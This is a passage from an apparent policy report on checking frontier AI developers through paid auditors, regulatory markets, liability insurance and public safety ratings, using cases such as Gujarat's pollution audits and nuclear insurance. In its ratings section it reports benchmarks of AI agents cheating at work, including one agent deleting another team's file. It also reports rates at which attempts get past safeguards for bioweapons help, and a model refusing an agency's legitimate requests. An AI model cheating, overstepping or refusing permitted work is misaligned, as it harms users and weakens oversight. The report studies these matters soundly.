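METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It says it is funded mostly by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier developers. Transluce is also unpaid for its OpenAI pilot. The developers do supply computing power or free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this isn't enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last point seems the most serious, because an evaluator needs access to do its work and the developer decides whether to grant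 it again. The social ties, by contrast, have not stopped METR from publishing findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

Charities can't pay for every audit, so many future auditors will charge fees. Suppose an auditor makes $5 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the work for four more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $10 million in expectation. A soft report might have a 2 per cent chance of exposure. The auditor would then have to lose more than $500 million on exposure before honesty paid. In general, an auditor that cared only about money would report honestly when

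q × L > p × n × f

where q is the chance that someone exposes a soft report, L is what the auditor then loses, p is the added chance that an honest report costs it the client, n is the number of years at stake and f is the yearly profit. Real auditors also care about their reputations and about doing the job properly. Still, the formula suggests what to change: break the link between the report and the next contract, or make exposure more likely and more expensive.

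### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested these changes in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required certain polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system:

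- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was in breach. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly on the plants that had not chosen them, so the difference came more from the incentives than from the auditors themselves.

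The plants then polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the most severe penalties from the regulator if audits were accurate. Honest audits changed behaviour here because a public authority could act on the results. The trial can't show how much each reform contributed, since the first three were introduced together. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

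The central pool and random assignment would be fairly easy to copy for AI. Repeating the readings would be harder, because two teams testing a model for hidden aims might both miss them, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar answers. A second team could still catch carelessness or a test that somebody had quietly dropped.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

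The conflict of interest became much more dangerous in the 2000s, when banks packaged mortgages into securities. A bank could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. A few banks provided much of the business, so an agency that lost one would lose substantial revenue. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities each working day, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the crash for the US government. Agencies eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that received the top rating that year.

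Conflict of interest was only part of the explanation. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once, and an agency without the conflict could have made the same error. But an agency has little reason to quickly correct an assumption that its clients like. AI auditing also combines weak measurement with powerful clients.

The case also shows a risk of compulsory auditing. Many American investors could hold only highly rated securities, partly because of government rules. Those rules created demand for ratings, but no regulator was responsible for their accuracy, and a bank could profit from a top rating even if the rating was wrong.

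### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a system that would supervise the auditors as well as the developers. Gillian Hadfield is a law scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be among the companies that such a system regulates. They first published the idea in 2019. It works in four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in driverless cars.
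2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government continues to audit them afterwards.
3. The law requires each company to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but the company can choose which one.
4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, checks compliance and penalises violations. It might, for instance, build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests the bank's AI systems.

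Hadfield and Clark think a regulatory market would fix weaknesses in both government regulation and industry self-regulation. Governments struggle to turn broad goals into technical rules that keep up with AI. Industry bodies have the expertise, but they end up making moral and political choices that belong to the public, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for faster progress. In a regulatory market, the government would make those choices, and licensed firms would compete to do the technical work well. The same firm could hold licences in several countries, which might make rules more consistent across borders. Hadfield and Clark don't expect the model to suit every case.

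The private regulators in current AI proposals are called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The nonprofit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation, but Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* makes certification voluntary. A developer that passes earns a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. An IVO can withdraw the seal if a model stops meeting its standards, and the state can withdraw the licence of an IVO that loses its independence from industry. Companies can accept this version more easily than Hadfield and Clark's, but a developer that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

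Connecticut has gone furthest, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A law passed in the spring of 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates will help a company defend itself in court but won't make it immune. California's SB 813 would have offered stronger protection against lawsuits, but it failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

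The federal FRONTIER Act is closer to the original idea because it would be compulsory. As introduced in July, the bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit how the companies manage risk and report to federal overseers. Reporting to officials with legal powers would be a large change from METR's position at Anthropic, but the developers would typically still select and pay their own IVOs.

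Regulatory markets can't work without a statute. A company can hire an auditor, but only a government can grant an IVO a licence with legal force and revoke it if the IVO is too lenient. Demand for IVOs also comes from law, which can either require developers to buy oversight or give those that do an advantage in court. Regulatory markets are therefore better understood as a way to design a statute than as an alternative to one.

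### Competition, talent and measurement

Hadfield and Clark count on competition to improve oversight. It will do that only if the government can tell good oversight from bad, because the developers who choose the IVOs may prefer a cheap and lenient one. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found evidence for this worry among credit rating agencies in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

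A government would find it especially hard to judge IVOs by results in AI, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose it wants each developer to have at most a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If five developers each run a 1 per cent risk for ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is 61 per cent (0.99 to the power of 50). If a lenient IVO lets each developer's risk rise to 3 per cent, the chance is still 22 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be fairly weak evidence of whether the IVO was strict or lenient, and the government would want to know much sooner.

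The government would have to rely on substitutes for the outcome, such as how often agents break out of a test environment. Even these measures are unsettled. The result of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, for example, depended heavily on how METR chose to measure it. A more promising approach is for the government to test the IVOs themselves by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing which of them find it, much as health authorities send laboratories samples whose contents they already know. An IVO that passed would have shown some skill, but only at finding the kinds of flaws people already know how to plant.

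Skilled auditors are also scarce. METR is already working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and developers can outbid almost anyone for its staff. A developer might even buy an auditor outright. The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire turned OpenAI down. If a law suddenly required every developer to be audited, firms that can check paperwork but not models could fill the gap. Phasing in the requirement would give the field time to train people. Public funding would also help, although government evaluators would have to come from the same small pool.

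The Gujarat reforms are the best-tested remedy for the conflict of interest. A regulator could charge developers a levy, pay auditors from the proceeds and assign them by lottery. A law could also require the conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods that OpenAI's protocols already include. But a lottery needs several competent auditors, and AI may not have them yet. Such a reform also needs political support. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea instead, and the commission never adopted it.

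AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, which would put the assessor's own money at risk. A less drastic option, which needs no new law, is for the Standards Authority to collect fees from its members and assign their auditors itself. However, a developer assigned a strict auditor could leave the Authority, whereas Gujarat's plants could not opt out of their audits.

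## Liability insurance as a price on risk

An auditor that wrongly approves a dangerous model may lose clients and reputation, but a liability insurer that makes the same mistake may have to pay the victims. Insurers therefore have a strong financial reason to find out how careful a developer is, and they can set its premium based on what they learn.

### From a lawsuit to a premium

If a developer's model damages a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue, and a court can order the developer to pay damages. A developer can buy liability insurance in advance, which pays damages and legal costs up to a limit in return for a premium. The insurer estimates how likely claims are and how large they might be. It can then charge careful developers less, inspect a developer's safeguards, make certain safeguards a condition of cover, or refuse cover. It can also leave the developer to pay the first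 part of any loss, and reject a claim if the developer broke the policy's terms.

None of this requires a statute about AI. In the United States and other common-law countries, people can sue a developer whose failure to take reasonable care injured them, under negligence law that judges developed in large part case by case. Plaintiffs are already using older law against AI companies. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI-written search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River.

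Legislatures can change the liability rules that judges have developed. The SAFE AI Act would widen developers' liability, and California's failed SB 813 would have narrowed it. In negligence cases, courts tend to judge reasonable care by comparing a company with its industry, so if no developer adopts an expensive safety measure, a victim may struggle to show that omitting it was careless. Only legislation is likely to fix this problem quickly. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, would remove it.

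### What a premium discount can pay for

The invented safety measure from earlier costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion harm by one percentage point. Suppose the developer has a policy with a $1 billion limit, and the cut applies to the year that the policy covers. The insurer would pay at most $1 billion after the disaster, so the measure saves it 1 per cent of that, or $10 million, in expected claims. It could justify a discount of about $10 million, which leaves the developer $190 million short. In general,

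discount ≈ Δp × C

where Δp is the cut in the chance of disaster and C is the amount of cover. For the discount to reach $200 million when Δp is 0.01, C has to be $20 billion. That is 40 per cent of the harm, the same share that an uninsured firm had to bear before it would buy the measure. If the measure cut the risk by one point every year for ten years, $2 billion of cover would be enough, ignoring interest.

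A developer probably could not buy $20 billion of cover. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout estimates that the largest single policies, for businesses such as airlines, are in the low billions of dollars, and that no company's combined cover exceeds $20 billion. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers sell AI cover, but the company did not fund the paper.

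Some developers would not want that much cover anyway. A firm with $5 billion in assets that causes $50 billion of harm can lose only $5 billion, so it is judgment-proof for the rest. Extra insurance would protect its victims more than its owners. If a law required the firm to carry $20 billion of cover, it would pay in advance, through its premiums, for harm that it could never pay for afterwards.

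Trout thinks Google, Microsoft and Meta could survive a $20 billion liability, but most smaller developers could not. OpenAI was harder to judge in 2025, when it expected $13 billion in revenue for the year. By the end of November 2026, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, according to Fortune, though it was still making losses.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful. Suppose a smaller accident would cost $800 million and the $1 billion policy pays for all of it. If the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, preventing the accident saves the developer nothing. This is moral hazard, and an insurer can limit it only if it can tell how careful the developer is.

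Catastrophes are hard to insure, even when everyone is honest, because they can produce many claims at once. An insurer with 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, can expect about ten fires and will rarely see more than 20. If 10,000 businesses rely on one AI model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that harms them all, the insurer still expects an average of ten claims a year, but it needs enough capital to pay 10,000 at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He worries more about thousands of connected claims. Insurance cannot cover human extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

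### When insurance has reduced harm

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when companies were taking too little care beforehand and the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. The paper finds several conditions that make this more likely:

| Condition | Why it helps | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The accidents are large and rare, and hurt outsiders | Customers do not already push the company to prevent them | True of the worst risks |
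| A few companies hold large policies | Close inspection is worth its cost | Few developers, but small policies |
| Liability is clear and strict | Preventing harm is cheaper than fighting claims | Mostly missing |
| Claims come soon after the careless act | Premiums can respond to behaviour | Likely for a cyberattack, less so for slow harms |
| The insurer knows which danger to look for | It can model the risk without much past data | Partly true |
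| The insurer is a specialist with few rivals, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own | It keeps the benefit of its own safety research | Missing for catastrophic risks |

Some of the best evidence comes from laws that made companies carry insurance. In a 2019 study that Trout cites, Judson Boomhower found that an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas improved small firms' environmental records and shifted production to larger, cleaner firms. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than a fifth after a state closed its public compensation fund and tank owners had to use private insurers, which charged more for risky tanks.

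Workers' compensation is a weaker example. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But machinery and working practices were also changing then, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to insurers.

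The results are worse for small, frequent harms. Some studies of routine pollution find that insured firms pollute more, and others find only a slight benefit. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar pattern, with fewer accidents but more pollution.

Cyber insurance has been profitable, but it has not necessarily made computers safer. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers' losses were only 32.4 per cent of their premiums. After a breach, however, some insurers provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing findings with the client, because a written account of the client's mistakes could help someone sue. This reduces liability but makes another breach more likely. More recently, insurers have begun to scan clients' systems continuously and to require protections such as multi-factor authentication, which should improve security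 more.

How well insurers can price rare disasters depends partly on whether they have thought of them. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious accident in 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government estimate at the time was one in 20,000 years, and the insurers' figure proved closer to the actual record. This may have been partly luck, because insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, which raises the risk implied by their premiums.

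Before September 11, 2001, American insurers did not anticipate the scale of the terrorism risk and usually covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Insurers have some warning about AI because developers and researchers have already described many possible catastrophes, but the list may be incomplete.

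### How the Price-Anderson Act insures nuclear reactors

The American system for insuring nuclear power is the closest thing to a working model for insuring AI catastrophes. In the 1950s utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers were reluctant to offer it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve both problems. It makes reactor owners responsible for all damages that courts award to the public after a nuclear accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owners must also give up most of their legal defences.

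Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give the current amounts:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurers of the damaged site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums, due only after an accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
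| 5% surcharge | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the primary policy. A site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million for it in 2025, or 0.22 per cent of the limit. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and can add a surcharge to the premium. Its plant scores tend to agree with the public regulator's reports and with INPO's private safety index.

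The retrospective premiums give each owner a reason to care about the safety of other owners' reactors, since an accident in Ohio could cost a utility in Arizona $158 million per reactor. But careful and careless owners pay the same amount. Victims might also have to wait for compensation, because the law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, and collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

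No American accident has used up the primary insurance. Three Mile Island, the most expensive, cost the insurers about $71 million, including legal costs. The larger layers are therefore untested and could prove too small. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The act would limit liability for a similar accident at three American reactors to $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy for nuclear power, while supporters say it guarantees victims compensation at little cost to taxpayers. In 2024, Congress extended the act to 2065.

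Two features of nuclear power would be hard to copy for AI. A public regulator licenses and inspects every reactor, so the industry's safety record is not evidence of what insurers would achieve alone. The pool also spreads the cost across 95 reactors. If five frontier developers shared the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, and the developer responsible might already be bankrupt.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

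Most business policies predate generative AI and do not mention it, so insurers may have to cover AI losses that they never priced. More than 60 American insurers filed to exclude AI losses from their policies in 2026, and state regulators approved more than 80 per cent of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. One insurer, WR Berkley, proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

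Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published two exclusions for general liability policies in January. One removes cover for physical injury and for advertising claims if generative AI was involved. The other removes cover only for advertising and personal injury claims, such as defamation. An insurer may choose not to use an exclusion it has permission to use, and AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply the ones it had requested. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most business clients had not checked theirs.

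An exclusion may discourage a business from using AI, but it gives the business no guidance on using AI more safely. CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal". Specialist policies come closer to the older pattern, in which a company gets cover if it meets a standard. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Beazley asks clients how they govern their AI before covering them. QBE will pay fines under the EU's AI Act only if the client can show it complied with the act's governance rules. These policies are small, with limits of at most $25 million to $50 million per client.

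Much of the argument for AI insurance comes from companies that sell it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that small AI vendors need insurance to win large customers, and must adopt the insurers' safeguards to get it. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded AIUC, which develops such standards and audits. Their account is plausible for small vendors, but Microsoft could promise to cover its customers' copyright losses itself. Another insurance start-up, Testudo, compiled the widely repeated figure that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. That figure does not show how many of the lawsuits will succeed or what they will cost.

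Insurers are only beginning to collect data on losses. A study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits found that deepfakes and copyright disputes make up much of the early record (Sellers, 2026, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*). Such cases could help an insurer price a policy for an advertising agency, but they provide very little evidence about the chance that a model will escape control.

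Frontier developers can buy more cover than most companies, but not nearly enough. OpenAI reportedly has a limit of about $300 million, which in the example would justify a discount of only $3 million for the $200 million measure. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Existing policies would probably exclude many of the worst cases anyway, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack that resembles war.

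### Requiring developers to insure

AI Frontiers would replace developer-chosen IVOs with compulsory insurance. An insurer also depends on developers for its fees, but its expected losses rise when it is too lenient. If it has sold a $2 billion policy and overlooks a fault that raises the annual chance of disaster from 1 to 3 per cent, it can expect to lose an extra $40 million a year.

That is an improvement, though it doesn't remove the conflict. At a 3 per cent annual risk, the insurer has a 74 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years. Managers who set the premium too low could collect bonuses and leave before anyone found out. A financially weak insurer might also be unable to pay claims.

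Trout expects little from a law that makes many companies buy policies of about $100 million and allows exclusions. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout instead recommends an insurance requirement for only the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, from a financially strong insurer that is not its own captive.

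Insurers may be unwilling to sell such a policy. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year, roughly 30 to 45 times the rate for a nuclear site. Insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. A strict insurance requirement could therefore halt frontier development. Trout considers that a failure, but someone who thinks an uninsurable technology is too dangerous to build might welcome it.

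Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the developers. They could form one without a new law, and federal law already protects insurers from much antitrust liability. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would have a strong incentive to stop any one of them from ruining the rest. But the members would be direct competitors with secrets to protect. If they could not agree, a government could require existing insurers to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

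In the example, even $2 billion of cover would justify a discount of only $20 million a year, a tenth of the cost of the safety measure. The insurer would probably influence developers more through inspections and conditions than through its prices. It would still need reliable information, so CSIS wants governments to license IVOs as well. If the insurer hired the IVO, it could get specialist testing without letting the developer choose the tester.

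### A government backstop

CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for AI losses too large and too closely linked for private insurers to cover. The experience with terrorism insurance is a good argument for doing this before a disaster. When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after 2001, major construction projects stalled because lenders required that cover, and the government had to step in.

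However, a backstop could weaken developers' incentives if it also limits what they owe. If Congress capped a developer's liability at $10 billion and paid the rest, the developer would bear at most 20 per cent of the $50 billion harm, below the 40 per cent at which it would buy the safety measure. Congress could avoid this by compensating victims first and then recovering as much of the money as the developer could pay. It could also charge developers for the backstop according to their risk, which Trout compares to a tax on the harm they might cause. To do so, the government would have to set a price that private insurers have been unable to set.

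Companies can buy insurance voluntarily, but both proposals need legislation because only a legislature can require a company's competitors to buy it or commit public money to cover what insurers won't. States already regulate insurance and could impose a requirement themselves, but a backstop worth tens of billions of dollars would almost certainly have to come from Congress.

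## Buyers, investors and public safety ratings

A careful developer can gain sales from customers as well as lower costs from insurers. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, the $200 million safety measure in the running example pays for itself if it brings in $400 million of extra sales, or 0.8 per cent of a $50 billion annual revenue. If delaying a release also loses the developer $300 million of profit to rivals, it needs $1 billion of extra sales, or 2 per cent.

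Reducing a danger will raise a developer's sales only if buyers care about the danger, can tell which developers have reduced it, and can switch to one of them. The first two conditions are harder to meet than the third. Switching is fairly easy in AI because a company that uses a model over the internet can often replace it with a rival's in weeks, though it has to test its own software again.

### What business customers ask for

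A large company usually questions an AI vendor about security before buying, then negotiates a contract that may require the vendor to report incidents, submit to audits or pay for certain losses. Tomei and colleagues compare such terms with the purchasing rules of Walmart and Apple, which influence their suppliers' working conditions and environmental practices.

Customers can get results this way when they are the ones at risk. Security flaws in Zoom's video calls became a scandal when the pandemic brought it millions of new users, who could easily have moved to another service. Zoom hired two outside security firms and introduced end-to-end encryption. But the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating Zoom's claims about encryption, so pressure from customers may not fully explain the changes.

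Buyers who can't inspect a product often rely on certificates. Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care certificates, these cover a company's procedures rather than its results, so two developers with the same certificate may sell very different models.

### Restaurant grades and crash tests

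Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to post in their windows in January 1998. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but few diners saw the results. Each city in the county decided when to make the cards compulsory, so the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie could compare restaurants under different rules. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), they used tax records to estimate that revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. An AI developer could pay for the safety measure if its revenue rose by about 0.8 per cent, a seventh of the gain at restaurants with an A.

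Jin and Leslie also found that inspection scores improved and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 per cent. The finding on admissions has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history hit southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Admissions then fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Some of the improvement in scores may also reflect more lenient inspectors, since many restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. The evidence that diners responded to the grades is therefore much stronger than the evidence that fewer of them fell ill.

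Carmakers used to say that safety doesn't sell. Arbel (2026) recounts in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts as a $9 extra in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet, while Volvo made a better belt standard three years later and built its reputation on safety. Buyers at the time had little way to compare how well cars would protect them. The US government began publishing crash-test results in 1979, from tests run at a higher speed than the legal standard required. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, later added its own tests.

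The institute introduced a side-impact test in 2003. About one in five of the first vehicles tested earned the top rating, but within about a decade nearly all new models did. Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund, who worked at the institute, compared the ratings with deaths on the road in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011). After allowing for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, they found that drivers of top-rated vehicles were 70 per cent less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of the worst-rated vehicles. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from buyers, because the government also tightened its side-impact standard in 2007.

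Both schemes gave people a simple grade for a danger that they faced themselves, and people had plenty of alternatives. The testers also didn't need the company's permission, since health inspectors arrive unannounced and the insurers' institute buys most of its cars from dealers. Anyone can buy access to a released AI model, but not to one that only the developer's staff use. Researchers can check crash tests against thousands of real crashes a year, whereas AI catastrophes are too rare to show whether safety scores predict them. Developers replace their models every few months, so a score may be out of date by the time anyone could check it.

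### Two ratings of AI developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence until June 3 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each developer in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute averaged the grades. No company earned better than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

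The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security start-up Gray Swan, tests models instead. It launched on December 1 with 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats at ordinary work. It has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

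| Developer | Company grade, July 2026 | Share of runs in which a model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The cheating rates are more useful to a customer than the index's grades. One of Google's models cheats almost eight times as often as another, and the company's C doesn't reflect that difference. The index may be more useful to an investor or a job applicant, who has to judge the whole company.

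No published study appears to show that either rating has changed a developer's sales or share price. The tracker is too new to have shown such an effect. The index has run since 2024, and its record is discouraging. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development, yet they still hold the index's top four places. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Several developers published fuller safety frameworks this year, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as American and European legal deadlines approached.

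### Why customers pay little to protect strangers

A business that uses an AI agent to fix its software is harmed directly if the agent cheats. It has much less reason to care about another of Gray Swan's benchmarks, which measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards and obtains help with biological weapons. The rate was 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, but Neon's higher rate does not affect the contracts it drafts for a law firm.

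Strong safeguards can make a product worse for an honest buyer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A business with less influence might have changed supplier.

The running example shows how small the incentive is. Suppose a bank would bear one thousandth of the $50 billion harm, or $50 million. A safety measure that cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point is then worth $500,000 to the bank. But the bank gets that protection without paying if other customers pay enough to persuade the developer. Even if all the customers shared the cost, and would together bear a tenth of the harm, the measure would be worth $50 million to them, only a quarter of its price.

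Car buyers have behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Michelle White, in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), estimated that for every fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes killed other people. Ratings that describe only how well a car protects its own occupants do nothing to discourage people from buying large vehicles. Some companies will pay for safety to avoid embarrassment or because their staff object to a reckless supplier, but they are more likely to do so after a scandal.

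### Investors and the stock market

Investors examine a company's risks before they commit money, a process called due diligence. They can then demand changes, pay less for the shares or refuse to invest. Tomei and colleagues give the example of BP, which lost 55 per cent of its market value after its Deepwater Horizon well spilled 4.9 million barrels of oil in 2010. After the spill, investors pressed BP to disclose more about its risks and improve its safety procedures.

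But investors had not prevented the spill. They also had a financial reason to care about the damage to other people, because BP had to spend $65 billion on clean-up and legal settlements. Investors will consider harm to other people only if they expect the company to pay for it, and whether an AI company would have to pay depends largely on the liability rules.

A stock market listing gives investors more information, because American securities law requires a listed company to describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The law also lets buyers of newly issued shares sue over false statements in the prospectus. The public learned through this kind of disclosure that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity. However, the disclosures cover danger to shareholders' money, so a cheap safeguard that protects only outsiders might never appear in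 them. They also depend on a statute, although not one about AI.

Investors who dislike what they read may be able to do little except sell. The founders of Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, control most of the shareholder votes. At Apple, which has no controlling founder, 37.5 per cent of the votes in February 2024 supported a union federation's request for a report on how the company uses AI. The proposal failed, though requesting a report is much milder than requesting a product delay. Nearly 1,400 investors who manage $59 trillion have endorsed the United Nations' principles for responsible investment, but endorsing them means agreeing only to consider such matters.

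### Tax credits, prizes and public contracts

A government can pay for protection that customers won't buy. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, wants it to offer tax credits for safety research, cheaper access to certified models, preference in public contracts, and a presidential medal. These rewards are easier to pass than legal duties because they impose no costs on developers, but they still need public money or an official decision, so the market won't produce them on its own.

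The research credit is modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. Arbel argues that AI developers also have plenty of money but spend too little of it on safety. OpenAI, for instance, promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, but the team received only 1 or 2 per cent.

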